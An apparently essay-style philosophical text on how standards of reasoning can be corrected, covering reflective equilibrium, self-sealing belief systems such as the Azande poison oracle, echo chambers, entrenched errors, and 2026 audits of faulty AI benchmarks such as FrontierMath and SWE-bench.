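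Saying that one's views are open to criticism is much easier than saying what should count as a good criticism of them. Taliga proposed that a position is open to criticism if we can derive its consequences and compare them with values we prefer. Cíntora tests this on a creationist who reads Genesis as literal history. The creationist studies the evidence against his view and invents a new hypothesis to explain away each piece. When others object to this method, he replies that he does not mind such hypotheses and that his standards put agreement with Genesis first. He has listened to his critics and answered them, so Cíntora cannot see what would make him irrational by Taliga's definition. The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos had made the same complaint about Bartley's position, saying there was little point in calling every position criticisable without specifying what the criticism might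 be.

Bartley's four checks partly answer this complaint. The creationist's theory conflicts with established geology and biology, so it fails the third check. But the creationist can hold that check open to criticism too, and reject it because it conflicts with Genesis. Bartley could then ask what problem the theory is meant to solve. If the creationist answers that it is meant to defend Genesis against any possible discovery, the theory does solve that problem, so it passes this check.

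## How can improvement in standards be told from drift?

A creationist who judges his theories by how well they defend Genesis can revise them for years and rate every revision a success. He has no way to notice if the revisions bring him no closer to the truth. Anyone who revises her own standards has a milder version of this problem, because the standard she has just adopted will usually pass when she judges it by that same standard.

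### A model of drift and lock-in

A toy model, invented here for illustration, shows that checking a standard only against itself can't detect drift. Let a number, s, stand for somebody's standard, such as how much evidence she demands before accepting a claim. Each year, fashion and accident move s up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If she judges s only by comparing it with s, the gap is always zero, so she gets a perfect score every year. Meanwhile, the variance of s grows by 1 each year. After 100 years the standard deviation is √100, so s is typically about 10 units from where it began.

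Now suppose that an external check also moves s a fraction k of the way towards some value b each year:

new s = s + k(b − s) + random step

The average gap between s and b is multiplied by 1 − k each year, so the average value of s settles at b. The variance, V, stops changing when V = (1 − k)²V + 1, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√(k(2 − k)), or about 2.3 if k is 0.1. The table shows how far s will typically be from the best possible standard in the long run, first if b is that standard and then if b is 5 units from it.

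| Strength of the check (k) | Typical error if b is right | Typical error if b is off by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

Over a long enough period, even a mistaken check is better than none. Someone who starts at the best standard and drifts without a check will typically be more than 5.5 units away from it after about 30 steps, and the typical distance keeps growing. But strengthening a mistaken check never brings the typical error below 5. It only causes lock-in by holding the standard s closer to the wrong value.

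An outsider who watched s for long enough could tell whether something was holding it in place. But they would have to examine b to find out whether that place was right, because s varies around b by the same amount either way.

### Is reflective equilibrium a sign of improvement?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that standards of reasoning need no outside check. In the 1950s he argued that rules of inference and the inferences people accept can be justified only by their agreement with each other, which philosophers now call reflective equilibrium. He admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular" but called the circle a virtuous one. If he was right, a reasoner who reaches reflective equilibrium has good standards, however she got there.

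Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, repeats an objection he had made earlier with the psychologist Richard Nisbett. Many craps players think that a seven becomes more likely each time the dice fail to show one, though the chance is one in six on every throw. Stich and Nisbett believed that players who commit this error, the gambler's fallacy, would still accept the principle behind it after thinking it over. The principle also matches the bets they make, and some nineteenth-century logic textbooks even endorsed versions of it. These gamblers' principle and judgments therefore fit together, yet hardly anyone would say that they reason well.

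Stich conceded that how many people would keep the fallacy after careful thought is an empirical question, but he didn't think his argument depended on the answer. He read Goodman as saying that being justified consists in being in reflective equilibrium, and a single possible gambler who kept the fallacy would be enough to refute that. Stich set aside the weaker claim that reflective equilibrium is evidence of good standards. His objection does less damage to this claim, because evidence can be useful even if it occasionally misleads. But the claim still requires some reason to think that bad rules fail the test of reflective equilibrium more often than good ones.

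One way to provide a reason is to make the test harder. In wide reflective equilibrium, a person's rules must also fit her views about psychology, language, the physical world and so on. A gambler who believes that dice have no memory would then have a conflict to resolve. Stich replied that people hold many strange philosophical views, so requiring rules to fit these views might let in more bad rules than it keeps out. He also pointed out that wide equilibrium is harder to refute partly because nobody can tell whether anyone has reached it. He and Nisbett had once proposed counting only the equilibrium of experts. But a community of experts could also endorse absurd rules, for example under the influence of an ideology, and we can't avoid this by defining experts as the people who reason well.

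Stich's more ambitious argument concerns what he called cognitive diversity. Suppose two cultures reason very differently, and each reasons well by its own idea of good reasoning. Members of either culture could examine themselves carefully and find nothing wrong. This would not tell someone which way to reason unless she already had grounds for preferring one culture's idea of good reasoning. Some followers of Wittgenstein would say that justification has to stop there. Stich agreed that it stops somewhere, but he thought people could still ask whether a way of reasoning leads to true beliefs, helps them predict and control nature, or makes them happy. These are external checks in the sense used here, and they can conflict. A comforting way of reasoning may be a poor guide to the truth, so people still have to choose which check to use.

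Baumberger and Brun have since defended the method in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, where they build on Elgin's work and require four things. A person's judgments, theory and background beliefs must agree. Her theory must serve her goals, such as precision or simplicity. If she gave up any of the judgments she started with, she must be able to explain why in a way that makes it plausible that she is still talking about the same subject. Finally, enough of her judgments must have some credibility apart from how well they fit the rest.

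That last condition allows an external check. If the gambler recorded several thousand throws, he would find that sevens are no more common after a long run without one, and this record would be credible whatever he thinks about dice. However, Baumberger and Brun also accept intuition as a source of independent credibility, and the gambler has a strong intuition that a seven is due. Where observation can't settle a question, people may have to rely mostly on intuition, so b could be wrong in the way the model describes. Baumberger and Brun seem to accept that equilibrium is not enough, since they hold that understanding a subject also requires a theory that meets some standard of correctness outside the equilibrium.

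They also report that on Elgin's account, the result can depend on the order in which a person deals with conflicts. It can certainly depend on the judgments she starts with. Suppose Maria and Tom are considering three cases of killing one person to save five: diverting a runaway trolley toward one person, pushing a man in front of the trolley to stop it, and killing a patient for his organs. Maria approves of the first two and Tom approves only of the first. Each then adopts whichever principle fits more of their judgments, and changes the judgment that doesn't fit. Maria adopts "always save the greater number" and comes to approve of taking the organs. Tom adopts "never kill one person to save others" and comes to disapprove of diverting the trolley. They began by disagreeing about one case and now disagree about all three, although each has removed every conflict from their own views.

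*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, turns the method of reflective equilibrium into rules that a computer can follow. In their model, an agent starts with a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. She accepts some of the sentences, chooses a theory, adjusts what she accepts to suit the theory, and then reconsiders the theory. Three measures guide her: how well the theory accounts for the sentences she accepts, how simple it is, and how faithful she has been to the sentences she first accepted. In simulations, this process could improve an agent's commitments, as defenders of reflective equilibrium had hoped. This answers critics who suspected that the method was too vague to state consistently. But none of the three measures compares the sentences with the world, and faithfulness rewards an agent for staying close to her starting point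 even if it was a bad one. Simulations of this kind can therefore show that a process makes a person's views more orderly, but not that it makes them more accurate.

### Four other tests

A better sign is success on problems that nobody had in mind when devising either the old standard or the new one, because nobody could have adjusted the standards to suit them. Whewell demanded that a hypothesis predict new kinds of fact for this reason. Such success can still mislead. In the 1840s astronomers could not make the orbit of Uranus fit Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier followed the rule that one should look for an unseen body before changing the law. He calculated where the body must be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit did not fit either, so in 1859 he used the same rule to predict matter circling closer to the Sun.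 Several people reported seeing a planet there, and astronomers named it Vulcan, but it does not exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 by changing the law. Finding Neptune was an impressive success on a new problem, but it could not show how far the rule would extend.

People may also be more confident in a standard if they reach it from independent starting points. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study that used agreement in a similar way. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 AI models from three companies 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Of 69 disputed questions, they judged the official answer wrong in 63 and the models' shared answer right in 61. But the models may also share mistakes, because AI companies train them on much of the same text.

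Even methods with truly different starting points can agree on a wrong answer. By 1900, physicists had estimated the age of the Earth from its rate of cooling and from how long the Sun could have kept shining, and the geologist John Joly had estimated the age of the oceans from the salt in them. All three methods gave ages between 20 and 100 million years, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Each method had an error that made the Earth look too young, though the errors had little else in common. The first method wrongly assumed that heat could only reach the surface by conduction through solid rock, the second left out nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered, and Joly underestimated how much salt leaves the sea.

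A third test is whether someone can explain why the old standard went wrong, and both MacIntyre and defenders of reflective equilibrium ask for something like it. But someone can correctly explain the old standard's failure and still propose a bad replacement. In the early twentieth century, many psychologists studied the mind by training people to report their own thoughts. Observers in Würzburg reported thoughts without mental images, observers at Cornell denied that such thoughts existed, and neither side could settle the matter. In 1913 John B. Watson correctly explained that each laboratory could blame the other's training because nobody else could check what an observer reported. He concluded that psychologists should study only behaviour. But many of his followers avoided theories about mental processes, and then struggled to explain how children learn language or why rats that had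 wandered through a maze without any reward could later find their way to food. By the 1960s many psychologists were again proposing theories of mental processes, which they tested by observing behaviour.

The same history shows the weakness of asking whether informed people ever go back. The question is often reasonable, because a person who knows both standards can notice losses that someone who knows only the new one would miss. Few medical researchers who understand randomised trials, for example, would choose to go back to comparing new patients with past ones. But in 1940 the question would have led to the wrong answer about behaviourism, since few American psychologists had gone back by then. Universities had trained many of the younger ones in a single approach, so they were not well placed to compare. A change of standards can reduce the number of informed people in this way, just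 as Hauptli's former rationalist may lose the habits she would have needed to see that leaving was a mistake.

These tests are useful even though each sometimes fails. They tend to fail for different reasons, so a standard that passes all four is more likely to be an improvement than one that passes only its own test. But all four depend on someone being able to recognise a solved problem or an error, and in philosophy people often disagree about what counts as either.

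### Repairing AI benchmarks

In 2026, auditors found serious faults in three of the best-known benchmarks, the sets of problems on which developers test AI systems. Benchmarks ought to be an easier case, because their problems have definite answers or come with automatic tests. Developers use the scores to decide which systems are better, so a faulty benchmark can have the same effect as a wrong b.

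FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced it with praise from two Fields Medal winners. More than 60 mathematicians had helped, and experts had reviewed every problem. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a mistake that these checks had missed. A formula in the first public example made no sense, and the problem's author agreed and thanked the reader who had noticed.

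The real error rate was far higher than 1 in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI promised a thorough human review before any new scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by June it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model scored higher on the new version, but their ranking stayed much the same.

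We would expect those higher scores if the corrections were right, since a model that solves a problem correctly loses the point when the official answer is wrong. But scores would also rise if the reviewers had replaced some correct answers with mistakes that the models share, so the higher scores can't show that the corrections were right. Mathematicians can check a correction by working through the problem. This is slow for problems that take specialists hours or days, and outsiders can do it only for the 12 that Epoch AI has made public.

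SWE-bench is a programming test built from real bug reports in open-source software and the changes programmers made to fix those bugs. An AI system reads a report and edits the program, and hidden tests check whether the edit works. The first version came out in 2023 and had many faulty tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 good ones, which it called SWE-bench Verified.

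OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of that repair. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's older models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working program that used another name would fail. OpenAI had deliberately chosen problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems it found make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500.

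Choosing failures to audit also made overly strict tests much easier to find than lenient ones, because nobody has a reason to check a wrong solution that passes. OpenAI found a different reason to distrust high scores. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the descriptions alone. In one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which it could only have known from training. Success on new problems is therefore a good sign only if the problems are new to the solver.

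OpenAI therefore advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less evidence that models had seen the answers in advance, but it did not report any audit of that benchmark's tests. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an outsider's audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. The auditor relied partly on Claude, so these judgments could contain errors too, but some are easy to confirm. One problem concerns a command that should return "true" when a value is not on a list. The test uses the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, but expects "false", so any correct program will fail. The most common fault in the sample was tests that were too lenient, which an audit of failures would probably have missed.

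In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as possibly faulty. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, human engineers judged 249 to be broken, and OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was unusable. The engineers had to judge each problem before they saw the automated analysis, which made their agreement with it more informative. But both groups examined only the flagged problems, so neither could find faults that the filter had missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

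People could recognise individual faults without trusting the benchmark, because an engineer can write a working program and watch the test reject it. It was much harder to know whether a new benchmark was better overall. SWE-bench Verified removed many bad tests but kept others. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after checking only for leaks, and although it had leaked less, it had serious faults of its own. Both changes fixed known faults, but only later audits showed what was still wrong.

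Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody publish a ranking of AI systems without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any requirements that the tests assume but the problems do not state, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the problems left after a clean-up. Outsiders could then check repairs one at a time, though they would not know in advance which repairs are good. They could also use the second score to see how far a ranking depends on the problems still in dispute.

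## How do belief systems protect their early errors?

OpenAI's auditors could find broken tests because they agreed that a test is at fault if it rejects a working program. Members of some belief systems never reach that kind of agreement, because they explain away any evidence against their beliefs or even count it as support. Such systems are called self-sealing. If one contains an early mistake, intelligent people can reason within it for generations without finding the mistake.

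### The poison oracle

The best-known description of such a system comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s. To settle important questions, such as who had bewitched a sick relative, the Azande gave a fowl *benge*, a poison extracted from a creeper. They addressed the poison in a ritual and took their answer from whether the fowl died.

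In *The Stability Of Beliefs*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1952) used Evans-Pritchard's book to ask how any set of beliefs can survive so much contrary evidence. Evans-Pritchard listed eight ways Azande could explain why the oracle sometimes answered yes and then no to the same question. For example, somebody might have gathered the wrong variety of creeper or broken a taboo, or the owners of the forest might have spoiled the poison in anger. Evans-Pritchard also asked what would happen if someone gave a fowl the poison without addressing the poison first. Azande had no interest in finding out, since nobody would waste good poison that way. If the fowl died, they would say the poison had been bad.

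Polanyi found three mechanisms that protect a belief system. Believers meet objections one at a time and answer each from parts of the system that nobody is questioning at that moment. He compared this to a dictionary, which explains any doubtful word with other words. Believers also have a reserve of extra explanations, which he called epicyclical after the circles astronomers once added to planetary orbits. Finally, rival ideas cannot begin to gain support. It would take many examples to convince someone that *benge* is an ordinary poison, but a person without that idea sees nothing important in any single example, so the examples never accumulate.

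Arithmetic shows why it matters that believers take objections one at a time. Suppose a man gives probability 0.6 to the oracle working and 0.4 to the fowls living or dying by chance. If the oracle works, he expects contradictory answers only when the poison is bad, say one time in ten. If chance decides, he expects them half the time. By Bayes' rule, he should multiply his odds, 0.6/0.4 or 1.5, by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a contradiction if the oracle works divided by its probability if chance decides. That ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. One contradiction should therefore reduce his odds to 0.3 and his probability to 0.23, and a second should reduce his probability to 0.06. Even though bad poison could explain each contradiction, each one should lower his confidence further, but it won't if he accepts the excuse and returns to 0.6 each time. He could also decide that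 bad poison is very common, but then he would have little reason to consult the oracle.

The Azande are not alone in this. Polanyi thought that scientists protect their beliefs by the same mechanisms. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the oracle poison for his household, and wrote that he found the oracle as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other he knew. Geschiere's *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later* contrasts the orderly explanatory system in Evans-Pritchard's book with the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft emphasise.

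### Thirty years of anomalies

In the 1880s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed that acids and salts partly split into charged particles (ions) when they dissolve in water. He thought the split and unsplit forms reach a balance, from which chemists can calculate a number that should stay the same however much water they add. For weak acids such as the one in vinegar, it nearly does, but for potassium chloride, a common salt, it grows about tenfold when the solution is a hundred times more concentrated.

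According to Polanyi, chemists measured such discrepancies for more than 30 years, printed them in textbooks and called them the "anomalies of strong electrolytes". He remembered being amazed when he first heard someone suggest, in about 1919, that the anomalies refuted Arrhenius's law. Chemists generally abandoned the law for these substances only when they had a detailed alternative based on the electrical forces between ions. Peter Debye and Erich Hückel published the best-known version in 1923.

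Calling a failure an "anomaly" protected a belief much as blaming bad poison did. But the chemists also wrote their failures down, even though nobody yet knew what they were examples of. When a rival theory appeared, its supporters had decades of measurements to test it against.

Polanyi's other, less reassuring chemical case began in the 1890s, when H. B. Baker reported that extreme drying could stop chemical reactions that are normally very fast. He dried some samples for as long as three years, so when other chemists failed to repeat his results, people could reasonably assume their samples were not dry enough. By the 1950s, chemists had lost interest. Polanyi says nobody had disproved the results, but they no longer fitted what chemists believed about reactions. He concluded that scientists select facts the same way the Azande do. He thought science was "more often right" in its selections,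 but he could say so only as someone who already believed in science. This concedes too much, because anyone who still suspects Baker was right can dry a sample for three years, and chemists would agree on what result would vindicate him.

### Theories that nothing could refute

Karl Popper complained that some theories fit whatever happens. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Sigmund Freud could say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has turned his impulses to a better use. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could say that both men feel inferior, and that the first needs to prove he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper thought that a theory that can explain both acts so easily gets no support from either.

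Popper also realised that determined supporters can protect any theory from criticism. In a passage that Ondráček (2021) quotes, he wrote that every theory can be "immunized", a term he took from the philosopher Hans Albert. He concluded there that scientists must refuse to use at least some of these defences.

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, develops a distinction he worked out with Johan Braeckman between defences that supporters add to a theory after it fails and defences that are part of the theory from the start. The movement that became the Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, expected Christ to return in 1873–74, and later explained that he had returned as an invisible spirit. Freud's theory already contained a defence. He held that everyone represses certain wishes and resists learning about them. If he was right, his critics should resist too, and should mistake their resistance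 for reasoned disagreement. A Freudian can therefore dismiss a critic on these grounds without adding anything to the theory.

It can be hard to tell whether a defence is built into a theory or is an excuse added to it. Parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic powers, have explained failed experiments by saying that the powers are elusive and that sceptical observers disturb them. This looks like an excuse, unless elusiveness was always part of the theory. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum insisted that we should not blame Freud's theory for the stubbornness of Freudians. Boudry accepts this where we can separate the two, but says that often nobody has the authority to decide what belongs to a theory and what is an excuse. The distinction is still useful to someone trying to correct a mistake, because she can drop an added excuse and keep the theory, but to drop a built-in defence she has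 to give up part of the theory.

### When objections raise belief

A theory with a built-in defence often predicts that people will object to it. The table uses invented figures to show how this affects someone who initially gives the theory a probability of 0.6.

| Chance of an objection if the doctrine is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an objection | Belief after no objection |
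|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

The first row describes an ordinary claim, which objections make less probable. In the second row, outsiders are equally likely to object whether the claim is true or false, so their objections leave its probability unchanged. In the third, objections are more likely under the doctrine than under its rival, so each one strengthens belief. Five objections with the same likelihood ratio raise the believer's probability for the doctrine to 0.92. She has followed Bayes' rule throughout, and she began by giving the truth a probability above zero.

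But the rule also means that if an objection would raise her belief, the absence of one has to lower it, as the last column shows. Polanyi describes a Soviet case that breaks this requirement. Zbigniew Stypulkowski was the only one of a group of Polish prisoners who refused to confess. His accusers took his denial as proof that the other confessions were genuine, and therefore as stronger evidence against him than a confession would have been. They would have counted a confession against him too. No consistent set of probabilities allows both a confession and a denial to make guilt more likely.

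How much a believer can learn from evidence also depends on how she describes it. If a guru has predicted that outsiders will call him a thief, his followers learn little when they do. They can learn much more from an audit that finds the temple's money in his private account, because he did not predict that. A follower who describes the audit only as "more hostility from outsiders" loses most of this information. Conspiracy theorists can discount even a detailed refutation because, as Boudry points out, they expect the conspirators to forge evidence and bribe witnesses.

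Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, applies a similar idea to communities. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps because they get their news from friends who think alike. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders, and they must accept beliefs that support this distrust in order to belong. Nguyen draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who gave his listeners reasons to doubt the honesty of anyone who disagreed with him. Hearing the missing arguments can burst a bubble, but it may reinforce an echo chamber, because members meet the opposition they had been led to expect.

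Members may also give too much weight to agreement among themselves. If a guru's disciples repeat whatever she says, their agreement adds no more evidence than extra copies of the same newspaper. Nguyen thinks that good practices, such as trusting people with a good reputation, may lead someone who grew up in an echo chamber further astray.

### Warning people about critics

Philosophers disagree about how far a warning about critics can make it rational to ignore them. In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby (2021) argues that if we are justified in taking a speaker's word, we are also justified in trusting her assessment of the evidence. If she adds that other people will disagree, she implies that she has taken their evidence into account, so we need not revise our belief much when we encounter that evidence. Begby calls the exploitative use of such warnings "epistemic grooming".

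Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning is itself evidence. Suppose you ask a stranger the time and she says it is two o'clock, but warns that others may say four. You should immediately trust her less. If somebody later tells you it is four, you may not need to change your mind further, but only because you have already allowed for the disagreement.

Butzer also considers a case that Begby gave in reply to another critic, the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Smith warns a hearer that Jones will disagree. The hearer has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. Butzer thinks she must still take Jones's expected disagreement into account at once. Suppose Smith's word alone would bring her confidence in the claim to 0.6, and hearing a contrary opinion from someone like Jones would then halve her odds, lowering her confidence to 0.43. If the warning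 makes her sure that Jones will disagree, she should go to 0.43 straight away, unless she has reason to think Jones is unreliable.

She has only Smith's word for it, so the dispute depends on whether her reasons for trusting him about the subject are also reasons for trusting him about his critics. They may be if Smith is a scholar who has read Jones's work, but they are much weaker if he is a cult leader, since he benefits when his followers distrust everyone else.

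### Errors that nobody defends

An early error can also survive even if no one defends it, because people have built on it. Wimsatt (2006), in *Generative entrenchment and an evolutionary developmental biology for culture*, observes that people learn many skills in sequence, with later ones depending on earlier ones, and that this lets a culture accumulate. Wimsatt (2019), in *Articulating Babel*, calls these dependencies "generative entrenchment". They also make an early element hard to remove.

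Suppose an archaeologist dates a tomb wrongly. She uses the tomb to date a kind of pot found inside it, uses the pots to date three villages, and uses each village to date two field systems. At the start, correcting the mistake would have meant changing one date. Now she has to recheck eleven. If she changes only the tomb's date, it will contradict the other ten, and her records will look worse than before. The ten also seem to confirm one another, although they all come from the same tomb. The harm done by the error has grown along with the cost of removing it, so the correction may well be worth making, but whoever makes it has to do all the work at once. (People and language models that learn from each other's writing could entrench mistakes in a similar way.)

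In the first half of the twentieth century, many archaeologists assumed that people in western Europe had learned to build great stone tombs from the eastern Mediterranean. They dated the western tombs on that assumption, then used the tombs to date much else. In 1959, the archaeologist Stuart Piggott rejected a radiocarbon date of about 2600 BC for Durrington Walls, an English site, as archaeologically unacceptable. In the following decade, scientists checked the radiocarbon method against tree rings and found that objects of that age were several centuries older than the method had indicated. Some tombs in Brittany proved to be older than both the pyramids and the eastern tombs that their builders had supposedly copied. Radiocarbon dating could correct the mistake because the rate at which carbon decays doesn't depend on what archaeologists assume.

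### What breaks them open, and when to resist

When no measurement is available to correct a belief, people may need to encounter a worked-out alternative. Robin Horton's *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (1967) emphasizes awareness of alternatives. Chemists gave up Arrhenius's law for salt solutions only once they had a replacement. But a member of an echo chamber may know the alternative well and distrust everyone who offers it.

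Nguyen thinks a person may then have to "reboot" her whole system of beliefs to escape. Escape can also be more gradual. Derek Black grew up in a prominent family of American white nationalists. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson invited Black to regular Friday dinners, and friends from that circle later went through the movement's claims with Black in detail. Black publicly renounced the movement in 2013. Most of the arguments had been available for years, but they had little effect until Black trusted some of the people who made them.

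Resisting criticism is sometimes reasonable. When Arrhenius first described his theory to his professor, Per Teodor Cleve dismissed it on the grounds that most new theories soon disappear. Cleve was wrong about this theory, but a scientist who accepted every new theory would usually be wrong. Polanyi also notes that scientists have often been right to set an anomaly aside, because they later explained it within the original theory. For example, astronomers were right to keep Newton's law when Uranus strayed from its predicted path.

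*From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* goes further, arguing that when many sources are trying to deceive people, joining an echo chamber may be a person's best defence. Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, holds that we are obliged to form and update our beliefs on the available evidence unless we have good reason to discount it. These positions are compatible if a warning can give us such a reason, which depends on the evidence behind the warning. A doctor may warn parents that some websites will blame vaccines for autism. The parents can reasonably discount those websites, because many large studies by other people looked for a link and would probably have found one if it existed. The guru's followers, by contrast, have only his word that his critics are spiritually blind.

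## Does self-correction need a community of different critics?

Cult members lose the help of outside critics by distrusting them, and even an open-minded person loses it if she works alone. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, but not through experience alone, because they need discussion to show them how to interpret it. Peirce wrote in 1868 that it is "most pernicious" to make single individuals absolute judges of truth, and he thought philosophers could hope to reach the truth only as a community.

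Astronomers discovered an error that a person working alone would probably miss. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for recording stars as crossing a wire in the telescope almost a second later than Maskelyne did. About 25 years later, Friedrich Bessel compared experienced astronomers and found that they also differed from one another by fairly steady amounts. An astronomer can average out random errors by repeating an observation, but a constant delay affects every repetition equally. Discussing this discovery, Popper granted that a Robinson Crusoe with an observatory on his island might detect his own delay, for instance by noticing that it changed. But public science found the delay without relying on such luck, because different observers' results contradicted each other.

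Comparing two astronomers shows that they differ, but not which of them is right. If every astronomer had the same delay, comparing them would not have revealed it.

### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino explained in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) why scientists often miss errors they share. Observations support a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and a scientist may not notice an assumption that everyone around her shares. For example, anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution saw early chipped stones as hunting tools. Others, many of them women, pointed out that people could have used the same stones to gather and prepare plants. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino observes that people worry about social values in science, which can affect scientists' reasoning unless they are vigilant, but nobody objects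 to values such as honesty and accuracy.

Longino thought that criticism can expose such assumptions if a community meets four conditions. It needs recognised public venues for criticism, such as journals that publish objections as well as new research. It needs uptake of that criticism, with members' views changing over time in response. Members must share some public standards, or a critic would have nothing to appeal to. They also need equality of intellectual authority, so that nobody's view wins because of their political or economic power. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino called this equality "tempered" because expertise can still count for something.

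Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity on Longino's account amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context. She concludes that Longino's reason for wanting diverse scientists is good but political, and has little to do with knowledge. Freedman is right that a community could meet all four conditions and still agree on something false. But a critic who does not share an assumption is more likely to notice it, so there is also a reason to want diversity for the sake of knowledge. How much such a critic adds depends on whether her blind spots differ from everyone else's.

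### A blind spot that every critic shares

Suppose five critics each have a 50 percent chance of catching any given error. If they are independent, all five miss about 3 percent of errors (0.5⁵), so together they catch 97 percent. Now suppose 30 percent of errors are invisible to all of them, perhaps because they had the same teachers. If each critic still catches half of all errors, each catches about 71 percent of the visible ones. Together they catch nearly every visible error, but only about 70 percent of all errors.

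| Critics | Errors caught if critics are independent | Errors caught if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 70% |

Adding more critics like these can't raise the share of errors caught above 70 percent. But a much weaker sixth critic, who catches only one error in five, would raise it to 76 percent if she were as likely to catch the errors the first five can't see as the ones they can.

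The five could easily conclude that they had found everything. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many errors a program contains by comparing two reviewers' lists, as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by seeing how many they catch twice. The engineers multiply the lengths of the lists and divide by the number of errors on both. If a program has 100 errors and two independent reviewers find 50 each, about 25 will be on both lists, and the estimate is 50 × 50/25, or 100. If the reviewers share the blind spot, about 36 will be on both lists, and the estimate falls to about 70. By that estimate, a group that has found 70 errors has none left to find, although 30 remain.

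### Networks of doctors

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a model from economics to ask how much researchers should know about one another's results. For example, doctors might be choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, although they do not know this. Each doctor starts with a random opinion. Those who favour the new treatment try it on their patients, while the rest use the old one, which teaches them nothing about the new one. After each round, every doctor sees the results of the colleagues she is connected to and updates her opinion by Bayes' rule. If unlucky results turn everyone against the new treatment, nobody tries it again and the community never corrects its mistake.

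In some of Zollman's simulations, communities were more likely to find the better treatment when each doctor saw results from fewer colleagues. A run of misleading results then discouraged fewer doctors at once, and some kept testing the treatment long enough to correct the mistake. These communities also took longer to agree.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, 2016) varied the settings of such models and found that the benefit holds only in a narrow range, where it is hard to tell which treatment is better. Suppose the old treatment cures 50 percent of patients and the new one cures 50.1 percent. A doctor who gives the new one to 1,000 patients will cure fewer than 500 of them about 46 percent of the time, so misleading results are almost as common as accurate ones. If the new treatment cured 60 percent, such a result would almost never happen,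 and limiting communication between doctors would only slow them down. Rosenstock and colleagues call decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". Their judgment seems right in general, since researchers seldom know in advance that they are in the narrow range.

### Does diversity beat ability?

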